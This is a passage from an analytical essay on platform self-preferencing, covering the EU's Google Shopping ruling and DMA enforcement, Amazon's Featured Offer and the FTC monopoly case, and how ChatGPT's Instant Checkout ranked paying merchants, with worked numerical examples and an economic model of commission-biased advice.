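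Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on page four of the results. The ten results on the first page receive about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on page two receives about 1%. Relevance explains only part of this difference, because moving the top result down to third place cuts its clicks by about half. This is position bias, the tendency to choose an item because of where it appears, regardless of its merits.

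After the practices began, traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the UK, 35-fold in Germany, 29-fold in the Netherlands, 19-fold in France, 17-fold in Spain and 14-fold in Italy. Certain rival sites suddenly lost 85% of their traffic in the UK, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France. The growth figures probably overstate the effect of the practices, since Froogle started from a low base and online shopping was growing anyway. The sudden losses are better evidence. They cover only some rivals, but the Commission found no other factor that could explain them, and the sites that recovered some traffic never got all of it back.

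At first, the box Google kept for its own service held organic results. In 2013 Google replaced them in Europe with groups of product advertisements, called Shopping Units. Clicking an advertisement took the shopper straight to the advertiser's shop.

### When favouring your own service is illegal

Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty allows a company to dominate a market but forbids it from abusing that position. The final ruling in the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024), sets out what a regulator normally has to show. The company must have departed from "competition on the merits", which means winning customers through better prices, choice, quality or innovation. Its conduct must also be at least capable of shutting out equally efficient competitors or hindering their growth.

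Google did not dispute that it dominated general search, where its share exceeded 90% in most European countries. But the Court said that a dominant company does not automatically break the law by favouring its own products over those of its rivals.

Three facts about this market were decisive. Comparison sites depended heavily on visits from Google, because a site with fewer visitors attracts fewer shops, becomes less useful and then loses more visitors. Searchers concentrate on the first three to five results and tend to assume the most visible ones are the most relevant. Rivals could not effectively replace the lost visits with apps, text advertisements or traffic from other search engines.

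The Commission had also claimed that Google's conduct harmed competition between general search engines, but Google won on this point. The General Court, which heard Google's first challenge in 2021, found no proof of even a potential effect on that competition and annulled that part of the decision, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) recounts. The General Court left the fine unchanged.

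A test that depends on the facts of one market is hard to apply to another. In *The implications of the Google Shopping judgement*, the law firm ADVANT Beiten found it difficult to draw clear criteria for future cases from the ruling.

### Google's three main arguments

Google argued that it had competed on the merits by improving its search engine, since pictures and prices help someone shopping for shoes more than a column of links does. It also said that it could not show rivals' results as reliably as its own. The Commission objected that Google applied its relevance criteria and promoted shopping results differently depending on whose results they were. It did not object to the criteria themselves or to the promotion of useful results. The General Court found that the improvements did not outweigh the harm to competition, and the Court of Justice did not reopen the facts because it hears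 appeals only on points of law.

The second argument was that Google had no duty to share its own box. In *Bronner*, a 1998 case, a newspaper publisher wanted to use a rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a dominant company must open up something it built for itself only if refusing would probably eliminate all competition from the company asking, the refusal has no objective justification, and there is no substitute for what it built. The Commission had not tried to prove any of these conditions for the box.

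The Court replied that the box was part of the results page, and Google already let comparison sites appear on that page. The dispute was therefore about the terms of access, so *Bronner* did not apply. An order to offer fair terms also interferes less with a company's property than an order to let competitors in. Google could also have ended the abuse by removing the box instead of sharing it.

The third argument concerned cause and effect. Google submitted studies, including an experiment, indicating that rivals' traffic barely changed when the boxes disappeared. The Court held that such studies were insufficient because they left the ranking algorithms in place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival gets 30 visits if Google uses neither practice, 20 with the box alone, 5 with the demotion alone and 4 with both. Removing only the box raises the rival's visits from 4 to 5, which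 makes the box look harmless, but removing both practices raises them from 4 to 30.

Google's objection still has some force. In this example, the demotion causes nearly all of the rival's loss, and the Commission did not object to the demotion alone. The box mainly sent many of the shoppers to Google's own service, when they would otherwise have scattered across other sites.

### An auction with the owner among the bidders

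The Commission ordered Google to position and display rival services by the same methods as its own, and left Google to work out how. Google kept the box and let rival comparison services bid for places in it. It made Google Shopping a separate unit, which had to bid in the same auctions and cover its bids from its own revenue.

PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* explains how the auction works today. A shoe shop cannot bid itself, so it gives its product list to a comparison service, which chooses which offers to bid on. When a shopper clicks, Google charges the comparison service, which may charge the shop in turn. Google shows the box only if enough advertisements meet its quality thresholds and the box is expected to perform better than the text advertisements it would replace.

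A rival that wins a place pays another company, while Google Shopping's payment goes to another part of Google. Suppose that, after running costs, a click is worth €0.80 to a rival and €0.60 to Google Shopping because the rival is better at the job. They bid for one place, and the winner pays the other's bid.

| Google Shopping's bid | Who wins, and the price | Rival's profit | Google Shopping's own accounts | Google as a whole |
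|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.60 (its true value) | Rival, €0.60 | €0.20 | €0 | €0.60 |
| €0.78 | Rival, €0.78 | €0.02 | €0 | €0.78 |
| €0.85 | Google Shopping, €0.80 | €0 | −€0.20 | €0.60 |

In the last row, Google Shopping loses 20 cents on paper. But the €0.80 it pays stays inside Google, so the group ends up with the €0.60 that the click is worth. Google would have received the same amount from the rival in the first row, so overbidding costs the group nothing. If the values were reversed and the rival overbid to win, it would pay €0.80 for a click worth €0.60 and actually lose 20 cents.

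The advantage shrinks as more rivals take part. If a second rival bids €0.70, an honest auction earns Google €0.70, so taking the place for itself costs the group 10 cents. If several rivals bid close to €0.80, taking the place costs the group nearly 20 cents, about as much as it would cost an independent company.

Google also benefits from a high bid that loses. In the middle row, the bid raises the rival's price by 18 cents, much as Amazon's soft reserve raised prices for its advertisers.

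Separate accounts help, because a unit that must cover its own costs cannot lose 20 cents on every click. They don't remove the advantage entirely, because an independent service needs a profit to satisfy its investors, while Google Shopping only has to break even. If a click is worth €0.80 to both and the rival needs 10 cents of profit, the rival can bid up to €0.70 and Google Shopping up to €0.80. This argument concerns incentives and is not evidence that Google Shopping has overbid.

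There is a reasonable case for the auction, since it applies one rule to every comparison service without requiring the Commission to decide which is best. Google was already charging for places in the box. But the harder rivals bid against each other, the more of their earnings they give to Google, whose abuse the remedy was meant to end.

### What the remedy achieved

Rivals got into the box, but mostly as bidding agents for shops. Most of the advertisements carry a "Shop now" label and link to the shop. Those labelled "Compare offers", which link to a comparison service, fill an insignificant fraction of the places, according to PPC Land. A separate unit promotes whole comparison sites, but it appears only after the shopper clicks a button above the box. A shopper who clicks on a rival's advertisement therefore usually goes straight to the shop and never visits the rival's site. The auction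 let rivals earn money but brought them few visitors, and the 2017 decision was about lost visits.

A court in Stockholm has since awarded damages to Klarna Technologies, whose group owns the comparison site PriceRunner. PPC Land puts Google's loss at £950 million and reports that the court found the abuse had never stopped. Other companies are preparing claims, according to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026). Damages claims may put more pressure on Google than the auction did, but courts award damages years after a rival has lost its visitors.

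### A ban that needs no proof of harm

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest online platforms, turns the principle into a general rule. Article 6(5) bars companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from others. The rule has applied to Google since 7 March 2024. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking it (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rest of the €890 million total concerned Google's app store.

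The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) covers Google's services for flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games as well as shopping.

According to PPC Land, the Commission had to show that Google offers a service distinct from its search engine, that other companies offer similar services, and that Google gives its own more prominence. The Commission did not have to define a market or prove harm. It also held that Google treats rivals unequally if it requires them, without justification, to become its business partners to get the same prominence, because that makes them suppliers to Google's own service. Comparison services that bid for places in the shopping box are in much the same position.

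Google's main defence was that a search engine may return information in any format, including a direct answer, so its shopping and travel units are just search results. The Commission accepted that results can take any format, but held that a unit goes beyond search when it lets people filter and compare offers with a view to buying, or when Google fills it from a preselected pool of sources instead of searching, in principle, all websites.

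The fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's annual turnover, against a legal maximum of 10%. The order to change the results page probably matters more, because Google risks recurring penalties if it does not comply.

In September 2026 Google redesigned its search results across the European Economic Area. It reworked the units for comparison sites and added units for suppliers, including for product searches (Southern, 2026, *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA*). Rival specialised services can now appear before Google's own (Mehta, 2026, *Google Search is being forced to change*). Google told Reuters that the redesign caused the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's 29-year history (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality*). All the figures behind that claim come from Google (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google made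 EU search worse, and announced it*).

A company can also comply with an equal-treatment rule by removing a feature, as Google did when it dropped its free product listings in Europe, which may well have been useful to shoppers. In November, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Shopping Dominating The European Product Search Results Post DMA* that Google Shopping still appeared 16 to 35 times more often than the runner-up, according to data from the search-marketing firm BrightEdge. These counts don't show whether Google favours its service or shoppers prefer it, but they give little sign so far that rivals have caught up.

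The dispute is not over. In July the Commission described Google's proposed changes for free shopping, hotel and flight results as "substantial progress towards compliance", but it was still assessing the changes to shopping advertisements. Industry groups wrote in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that how compliance would work in practice remained unresolved. Google was weighing an appeal against the fine that summer. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) covers a different appeal, against an order to share search data with competitors.

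### One answer and no list

The July decision does not cover AI Overviews (the generated summaries on Google's results page) or AI Mode (its conversational version of search). Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and the Commission is still discussing these proposals with the company.

If a shopper asks Google for the best running shoes under €100 and the generated answer names a single pair, that is not in itself self-preferencing, because Google doesn't make shoes. But Google may be favouring its own comparison service. On the old results page, a shopper could at least find a rival comparison site by going to page four. With a single generated answer, Google does the comparing itself and may not mention any rival.

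There are good reasons to apply the *Google Shopping* reasoning here. The Court relied on people's tendency to trust the most visible results, and a single answer is the only result they see. AI Overviews appear on the same results page that Google used to favour its comparison service. The DMA decision also counts any form of relative prominence as ranking, so the lack of a numbered list is no defence. If Google picked the shoes from product feeds supplied by its partners, the Commission's argument about preselected pools would apply too. Meta's Muse, which seems to rely mainly on Meta's own catalogue, would fit that description, although the DMA duty binds only services that the Commission has designated.

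The first argument against applying the decision to AI agents is that Google both promoted its own service and demoted its rivals. An answer with room for one product omits all the others, which is different from demoting them. A regulator would have to show that the system would have chosen differently if the service behind the recommendation had belonged to someone else. Investigators could test this by asking the same question many times and changing only the ownership of the service. But generated answers vary from one run to the next, so the evidence would be statistical and easier to dispute than a link's position on page four of the search results.

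The argument over *Bronner* could also come out differently for an AI assistant. Google lost it because rivals already had access to its results page. A company whose assistant has only ever answered from its own catalogue has given rivals no such access, so it could argue that they are asking it to open a private facility. If a court agreed, the strict *Bronner* conditions would apply, and a closed assistant would be at less legal risk under Article 102 than an open one. Under the DMA reasoning, by contrast, a closed pool of sources counts against the company. The DMA therefore looks like the better tool for AI answers, at least where it applies.

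It does not apply widely yet. Google's 2023 designation covered eight services, including Search, Shopping and Maps, but not its Gemini assistant. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court interpreted "separate product" narrowly in a case about AI Overviews and acknowledged that it is unresolved whether such summaries count as part of a search engine. Article 102 is even harder to apply to independent assistants. AI assistants still supply only a tiny share of retailers' web traffic, so it would be hard to argue that comparison sites depend on any one of them as they depended on Google.

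It is also unclear what equal treatment would require when an assistant names only one product. Auctioning that place would give the shopper the highest bidder's shoes, and the assistant's owner could bid against its rivals with the same advantage as Google Shopping. Google could instead link to rival comparison services beside the answer, though few people may click on them. Another approach is to let people change assistants. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes binding measures, issued a week before the fine, that give competing AI services equal access to features of Android phones. A shopper could then choose an assistant, but that assistant might still favour its owner's services.

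## Amazon's Featured Offer: a marketplace that competes with its sellers

Google's shopping box favoured Google's comparison service, but Google did not sell the products shown in it. Amazon runs a marketplace, sells on it in competition with outside sellers, and decides which seller gets the order when several offer the same item.

### One button, many sellers

Amazon puts all the offers for one new product on a single page. Lee and Musolff (2023), in *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search*, give the example of a pair of Clarks boots in one colour and size. Zappos asks $57.68 and ships from Amazon's warehouses through a paid service called Fulfillment by Amazon, while BHFO asks $54.99 and does not use the service. The page has one "Add to Cart" button and one "Buy Now" button, and Amazon decides whose boots they sell. Amazon calls the chosen offer the Featured Offer,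 and most sellers and researchers call the panel with the buttons the Buy Box.

A shopper who prefers another seller has to open a separate list, and few do. *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon* (Gleason, Zhang and Wilson, 2026) cites the FTC's figure that 98% of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box. Lee and Musolff estimate that 34% of shoppers consider only the featured offer. The rest are willing to consider other offers, but the featured one is often good enough that they take it.

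Software already picks the seller for most orders on Amazon. An AI shopping agent that presses "Buy Now" accepts that pick, unless its provider has told it to read the full list of offers.

### What wins the button

Amazon says it considers price, shipping, customer service, availability and returns when choosing the Featured Offer. Lee and Musolff estimated how much each factor counts, using records from a company that adjusts prices for Amazon sellers. The records cover 50,486 products and 49,069 merchants from August 2018 to March 2020. Amazon notified the company whenever an offer changed, so they could see which offer Amazon featured next.

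Raising an offer's price by 1% cuts its chance of winning by about a fifth. The table shows each of the other factors as the price increase that would cancel it out, measured as a share of the manufacturer's suggested price.

| Advantage | Price rise that cancels it |
|---|---|
| Using Fulfillment by Amazon | 12.4% |
| Very fast dispatch instead of very slow | 9.9% |
| Being Amazon, on top of the fulfilment advantage | 5.7% |
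| Very many customer ratings instead of very few | 1.3% |
| A very high share of positive ratings instead of a very low one | 0.7% |

On a $100 pair of shoes, Amazon could charge about $18 more than an otherwise identical seller who ships independently and still have the same chance of winning the Featured Offer. Two-thirds of that gap comes from the fulfilment service, which outside sellers can buy. Raval's *Steering in One Click* (2021) similarly finds that Amazon's preference for its fulfilment arm affects prices and outside sellers' success much more than its preference for its retail arm does.

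Amazon's general counsel told Congress that the company applies the same criteria to itself as to other sellers. Those criteria can still favour Amazon if one of them is the use of a service that Amazon sells. In Lee and Musolff's data, 87% of featured offers used Fulfillment by Amazon, while only 42% were the cheapest. When Amazon was among the sellers, its offer was featured 65% of the time.

Some of this lead is probably deserved, since shoppers may trust Amazon more to handle returns and keep out counterfeits. But Amazon also has a financial reason to favor its own offers. In a hypothetical example, Amazon buys a pair of shoes for $75 and sells it for $100, while an outside seller offers the same pair for $95 and pays Amazon a 15% commission. Amazon makes $25 if it features its own offer and $14.25 if it features the outside seller's. Featuring its own offer therefore earns Amazon $10.75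 more and costs the shopper $5 more. Still, Amazon needs outside sellers, who account for about 60% of sales in its store and will leave if their offers are never featured.

### Should the operator be allowed to sell?

One remedy would be to make Amazon choose between running the marketplace and selling on it. In *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (2022), the economists Hagiu, Teh and Wright found that banning platforms from doing both tends to help outside sellers at the expense of shoppers, even if the platform copies sellers' products and favours its own.

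The platform's own product limits what other sellers can charge. Suppose one seller has a new running shoe that shoppers value at $100. With no competition, it can charge nearly $100. If Amazon sells a plainer shoe that shoppers value at $85 for $75, they gain $10 by buying it, so the seller can charge at most $90. A ban on Amazon's shoe would raise the seller's price by about $10.

Hagiu, Teh and Wright view narrower rules against copying and self-preferencing more favorably, but Cornerstone Research (2025), an economic consultancy, cites their paper for the finding that a ban on self-preferencing does not always benefit consumers. Theory suggests that a platform that loses one source of income has several good alternatives.

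### An auction and an algorithm with the same result

Bar-Isaac and Shelegia (2023), in *Monetizing Steering*, ask how a marketplace that sells nothing itself should charge for the best position. In their benchmark model, two identical sellers offer the same product, and each shopper sees only the seller the marketplace puts forward. The marketplace takes a percentage of each sale and awards the position either by auction or by an algorithm that uses the sellers' prices.

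These numbers are invented, but the steps are theirs. A pair of shoes costs either seller $60. Shoppers buy 100 pairs minus one for every dollar of the price, so they buy 40 pairs at $60 and 20 pairs at $80. A company that owned both the marketplace and the shops would charge $80, the most profitable price, and earn $20 on each of 20 pairs, or $400.

With an auction, the marketplace should charge no commission. The winner will be the only seller that shoppers see, so it will charge $80 and earn $400. Both sellers know this, so each bids $400. The winner pays its rival's bid, and the marketplace collects the whole $400.

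With an algorithm, the marketplace should charge a commission of 25% and give the position to the seller with the lower price. The sellers undercut each other because the loser sells nothing. They stop at $80, where a seller keeps $60 after commission and just covers its cost. The marketplace collects $20 on each of 20 pairs, again $400.

| Commission | Method | Price | Pairs sold | Marketplace earns | Shoppers' total gain |
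|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Auction | $80 | 20 | $400 | $200 |
| 0% | Algorithm | $60 | 40 | $0 | $800 |
| 25% | Auction | $90 | 10 | $300 | $50 |
| 25% | Algorithm | $80 | 20 | $400 | $200 |

The last column shows the total difference between the most each buyer would have paid and the price. In the third row, the commission raises the winner's effective cost to $80, and the winner then adds its own markup. Economists call this double marginalisation, and it is why commissions and auctions work poorly together.

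For any fixed commission, shoppers pay less with the algorithm. But the marketplace also sets the commission, and when it picks the best commission for each method, the price, the marketplace's profit and the shoppers' gain are the same under both.

Inspecting a shopping agent's rankings may therefore not be enough to police it. Always recommending the cheapest seller is as fair as a ranking rule can be, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with it, even though shoppers in the example still pay $80 for shoes that cost $60.

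The equivalence depends on the marketplace setting the right commission for each product, and real marketplaces set commissions far more coarsely than that. In June 2022, Amazon's Canadian site listed 23 categories with commissions from 6% to 45%, most often 15%, for an estimated 350 million or more products. When one commission covers many different products, an auction does better because its best commission is zero for all of them.

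The algorithm does better than an auction if one seller has much lower costs than the others. In an auction, that seller only has to outbid a weak rival and keeps the rest of its profit. With an algorithm, a marketplace that is willing to leave the position empty can withhold it until the seller charges the price the marketplace wants. The algorithm also does better when many shoppers compare all the sellers. Those shoppers don't raise sellers' bids for the position, but the marketplace still earns commission on their purchases.

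Amazon charges sellers commissions and also sells them advertising. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia cite estimates that commissions take about 15% of what shoppers pay and advertising about 5%, with later evidence putting advertising closer to 15%. They warn against regulating only one of the two, because a cap on commissions could push a marketplace towards advertising auctions and raise prices, and a ban on advertising could lead to higher commissions.

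The model leaves out differences between sellers, so it cannot be used to measure the harm from recommending the wrong one. It also leaves out other places to shop. If a seller offered the same shoes for $65 on its own website, shoppers who knew about it would buy there, and the marketplace could no longer hold the price at $80. A marketplace in this position would gain a lot from stopping sellers' discounts elsewhere, which is what the FTC accuses Amazon of doing.

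### Does the tilt hurt shoppers?

Lee and Musolff fitted a model of shoppers, sellers and Amazon's algorithm to their data, then simulated the market without the advantage the algorithm gives Amazon. They found that this advantage, worth about as much as a 6% discount, benefits shoppers slightly, by $9 per product per month. Shoppers prefer Amazon's offer to an equally priced rival's, so an algorithm that favors Amazon often picks the offer they would have chosen. The advantage had almost no effect on prices or on how many sellers entered.

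The Featured Offer system as a whole had a much larger effect. It lowered the price of the cheapest offer by an average of 28% of the suggested price, because sellers compete hard for the button. It also reduced the number of sellers by 4.4 per product, mostly ones with high costs.

The finding about Amazon's advantage is less secure. It assumes that Amazon keeps its prices the same, but the paper calculates that a rise of more than 2% could turn the benefit into a harm, and a 6% head start gives Amazon an obvious reason to raise prices by more than that. The data also cover the sales of only one merchant per product, the one using the repricing company, so shoppers' preference for Amazon's offers has to be inferred without data on Amazon's sales.

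Amazon can also favour its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, in search results. This affects which products shoppers see, whereas the Featured Offer affects which seller they buy from. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, asked 184 frequent Amazon shoppers to install a browser extension, which recorded 228,281 results from 3,019 searches. Amazon's brands appeared about six positions higher than other products in the same search, partly because they were cheaper and had more reviews. After accounting for price, ratings, delivery and relevance to the search, the gap was about four positions. By comparison, a paid advertisement raised a product by six to seven positions.

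Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, found a much larger lead of 24 positions, using over 8 million results from 22 Amazon sites. He could control only for basic product characteristics, which probably explains some of the difference. But Amazon's lead was also large compared with those of 142 other popular brands, so shoppers' preference for familiar brands is unlikely to explain all of it.

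Neither study shows that shoppers are worse off. Amazon has click and purchase data that the researchers lacked, so its ranking may reflect what shoppers prefer. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) studied the effect on shoppers more directly with an experiment that hid Amazon's brands from some of them.

In 2023 they recruited Americans who shopped on Amazon at least two or three times a month, and 1,579 of them completed the shopping task. Each chose six household products, such as batteries or paper towels. One in three participants, picked at random, received one of the products they chose, which gave everyone a reason to choose what they wanted. The extension left the site unchanged for one group, removed Amazon's brands for another, and removed the same number of randomly chosen products for a third group.

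Without Amazon's brands, people bought similar products. The average price was $20.58, compared with $21.16 in the unchanged group, and the average rating was 4.6 stars in both. The products they chose had about a third fewer reviews. People did not search longer or visit other shops more often.

These results suggest that few shoppers would miss Amazon's brands. In the paper's model, however, removing them reduces consumer surplus (the difference between what shoppers are willing to pay and what they do pay) by 5.4%, or $0.17 per search. Only about a tenth of that loss comes from rivals raising their prices. Most of the rest comes from having fewer options. Because every product tends to have some value to somebody in models of this type, I trust the experiment's plain comparisons more than the 5.4% estimate.

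The experiment also bears on rules against self-preferencing. When the researchers simulated moving Amazon's brands down to the positions that their characteristics justified, shoppers came out slightly worse, because some of them like those brands and benefit from finding them quickly. Farronato and colleagues studied only frequent Amazon shoppers who use a computer, and they did not model sellers entering or leaving the market. (Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after completing the research.)

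Together, these studies provide little evidence that Amazon's favouritism harms shoppers much in the short run. They compare offers only within Amazon's store, so they cannot detect harm through prices at other stores.

### Europe's remedy: a second offer on the page

In December 2022 the European Commission closed two investigations into Amazon by accepting binding commitments from the company, without finding that it had broken the law. Amazon agreed to treat all sellers equally when it chooses the Featured Offer.

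Amazon must also display a second offer, with the same information and the same way to buy, if it differs enough from the featured one in price or delivery. For the Clarks boots, a shopper might see the Zappos offer with fast delivery and, below it, the cheaper one from BHFO. This helps shoppers who never open the full list, though Amazon's algorithm still picks both offers.

Other commitments bar Amazon from using outside sellers' private data to run its own retail business and let sellers in its Prime programme choose their own delivery company. Italy's competition authority had already ruled against Amazon in 2021 for favouring sellers who used its fulfilment service.

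Because the Commission accepted promises, the case did not settle whether the reasoning in *Google Shopping* applies to a marketplace.

### The FTC's monopoly case

On 26 September 2023, the FTC and a group of states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. Their central claim about the Featured Offer is that Amazon takes it away from sellers who charge less elsewhere.

Amazon's contracts once barred sellers from offering lower prices on other sites, a condition known as price parity. Amazon dropped the clause in Europe in 2013 and in the United States in 2019, under pressure from regulators and politicians. But the FTC alleges that Amazon has enforced the same rule since 2015 through an internal mechanism that disqualifies a seller's offer if Amazon finds a lower price at certain competitors. The complaint calls this mechanism "Select Competitor – Featured Offer Disqualification",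 according to The Sling's *The Harm to Consumers and Sellers from Universal Commerce Protocol*.

This could raise prices. Suppose a seller pays $60 for a pair of shoes and sells it on Amazon for $100. Amazon takes 30%, leaving the seller $10. Selling through its own website costs $10 a pair, so the seller could charge $85 there and make $15. The shopper would save $15 and the seller would earn $5 more.

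Suppose Amazon notices and withdraws the Featured Offer. The seller can win it back by cutting its Amazon price to $85, at a loss of 50 cents a pair, or by raising the price on its own website to $100. If most of its sales come from Amazon, it will raise its website price, and Amazon's fees will then raise what people pay on other sites.

Such a rule matters more when Amazon's fees are higher, because sellers could then save their customers more elsewhere. Knox (2026), in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, uses an advocacy group's research to put Amazon's total take at around half of what sellers earn there. According to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, the FTC and the states say that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year.

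The retailer Zulily has sued Amazon on similar grounds. ILSR (2026), an advocacy group critical of Amazon, reports Zulily's claim that half of the sellers it shared with Amazon left Zulily within a year.

### Amazon's defence, and a test of it

Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust. Its published policy allows it to remove the Buy Box when a price would "harm customer trust", and it checks prices on other sites as well as its own. There is a good argument for this, since a shopper who pays $100 on Amazon and then finds the same shoes for $85 will feel cheated, and no shop wants to recommend a bad deal. But a seller can close the gap either by lowering the Amazon price or by raising the other one, and the rule works equally well for Amazon in both cases.

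Gleason and colleagues tested the two explanations by tracking 17,754 products every hour for eight weeks in spring 2024, along with offers from 59,301 competing websites. In 6.4% of the hourly observations, Amazon featured no seller and the page showed only a link to "See All Buying Options". The researchers had deliberately picked products whose prices or sellers tended to change, and the figure was 1.5% in a broader sample.

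They then looked at what made the button disappear from one hour to the next.

| Event | Increase in the chance of losing the button that hour |
|---|---|
| The featured seller leaves and no comparable offer remains | 4.8 percentage points |
| The featured seller raises its price by 10% or more | 4.3 percentage points |
| Walmart is cheaper than Amazon | 0.22 percentage points |

The two largest causes fit Amazon's explanation that it hides the button when no good offer is left. Cheaper prices at Walmart had a much smaller effect, but that effect applies every hour. If the risk stayed constant, a product that was cheaper at Walmart for a whole day would have about a 5% extra chance of losing the button. This is an average, and the chance could be much higher for some products, since 81% of products never lost the button.

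When products lost the Featured Offer, they fell sharply in the search results within an hour, their advertisements disappeared within 12 hours, and their sales rank was 12% worse after two days. Prices on competing sites did not change measurably in that time.

This last result is only weak evidence against the FTC's claim. If sellers already fear losing the button, they will not discount elsewhere, leaving no discounts for Amazon to punish or researchers to observe. The study also took place in 2024, five years after Amazon dropped the contract clause and six months after the FTC sued, when the company had good reason to be careful. It is therefore better evidence of Amazon's behaviour then than in the years the lawsuit covers.

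### The trial

Judge John Chun will hear the case in Seattle without a jury, and the trial is set for 29 March 2027. The date could still move. Law360 reported in October that the two sides were disputing it after a California judge remarked that the January start of a parallel state case was unrealistic. Rhodes still gave the March date on 30 November. Both sides answered each other's pretrial requests on 25 November, and their final replies are due on 23 December.

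Rulings in the related cases have so far been mixed. In August 2026 the California judge refused to block Amazon's alleged price-fixing before trial, criticising the state for asking late and not showing that the conduct was continuing, according to Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*. In October a federal judge in Seattle let part of a lawsuit by shoppers proceed as a class action. The shoppers say Amazon's policies made them pay more on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces, as Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit* reports.

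### Price parity and AI checkouts

The outcome matters for shopping agents because much of their value comes from finding the same product for less elsewhere. If sellers cannot safely charge less on other sites, an agent that searches the whole web will find the same price everywhere.

Price parity may already be reaching AI checkouts. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, developed with retailers including Walmart and Target, lets shoppers buy inside AI Mode. When critics said it could raise prices, Google responded by describing its rules, which *The Sling* interprets as a parity policy that bars merchants from selling a product for less elsewhere. *The Sling* concedes that Google could cite Amazon's strength as evidence that Google has no monopoly in shopping. A parity rule from one small AI checkout would probably do little harm, since sellers could leave. If several large providers adopted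 one, a seller that wanted to advertise a lower price on its own website would have to give up most AI-assisted sales.

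## ChatGPT: from a fee on sales to labelled advertising

Google and Amazon were already large when regulators began to ask whether they favoured themselves, whereas OpenAI is still working out how to earn money from shoppers. In September 2025 it began charging merchants a fee on purchases made inside ChatGPT. In February 2026 it started testing advertisements, and in March it largely gave up the fee. It promised that neither the fee nor the advertisements would affect what ChatGPT recommends.

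### Six months of Instant Checkout

Instant Checkout opened on 29 September 2025. US users could buy from US Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, one item at a time. OpenAI said that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow soon. Merchants paid a "small fee" on each completed purchase, but OpenAI did not give the rate in its announcement.

Few shops joined. On 3 March 2026 Shopify's president told an investor conference that about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT and Google's tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. A month earlier, Shopify had given the research firm Forrester a figure closer to 30 and rising, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. Either figure is a tiny share of Shopify's millions of merchants.

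The next day Gehan and Muppidi (2026) broke the news of the retreat in *OpenAI Scales Back Shopping Plans for ChatGPT*. A spokesperson said that checkout was "transitioning to apps", small programs that merchants build to run inside ChatGPT. Most merchants with such apps seem to send buyers to their own websites to pay, according to Forrester's *Agentic Payments In B2C Commerce*. For those purchases, ChatGPT again refers customers to merchants, as search engines do.

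OpenAI said on 24 March that the first version had not offered enough "flexibility", according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. Other accounts point to shoppers' habits and to technical gaps. In a Forrester survey that month, regular users of AI answer services in the US, UK and Canada used them most for asking general questions and researching products, and least for completing a purchase. Forrester also blames the product data. ChatGPT usually had access only to what a shop's website offered, so it could show items that were out of stock or that the merchant had never meant to sell through a chatbot. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* adds that OpenAI never built a system for collecting state sales taxes, and takes this as a sign that sales stayed small, though the lack of such a system could equally have helped keep them small.

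### Were paying merchants preferred?

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Instant Checkout items "are not preferred in product results". In the next sentence, it listed "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" among the factors ChatGPT considers when it ranks merchants selling the same product. Both statements can be true because the first concerns which products ChatGPT shows and the second concerns how it ranks the merchants for each one. Kahn (2025) amended *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* a day after publication to make this distinction clear.

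The promise therefore covered the choice of product but not the choice of seller. Suppose one shop sells a pair of shoes for $92 without Instant Checkout and another sells the same pair for $95 with it. If ChatGPT lists the $95 shop first and the buyer chooses it, the buyer avoids filling out a form but pays $3 more, and OpenAI collects a fee that the other shop would not have paid.

Such a ranking can have a legitimate purpose, since many buyers would pay $3 to avoid typing in an address. But OpenAI did not publish how much weight the factor carried, so outsiders could not tell whether it matched what the convenience was worth to buyers. As with Fulfillment by Amazon, a seller could improve its place by paying the company that does the ranking.

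The effect was probably small. Etsy's sellers mostly sell handmade or vintage goods, so two sellers rarely offer the same item, and almost no Shopify merchants had joined. An attentive shopper could also see which merchants were paying, because only their products had a "Buy" button.

### When commissions bias advice

The economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani have studied advisers paid by commission, mainly with financial advice and health care in mind. In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), a customer must choose between products A and B without knowing which is suitable. An adviser has better information and believes with probability q that A is suitable. The adviser gains w from a suitable recommendation, through reputation, avoided lawsuits or a clear conscience. The sellers pay the adviser commissions of t(A) and t(B).

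Recommending A is worth t(A) + q × w to the adviser. Recommending B is worth t(B) + (1 − q) × w. The adviser therefore recommends A whenever

q > 1/2 − (t(A) − t(B)) / 2w.

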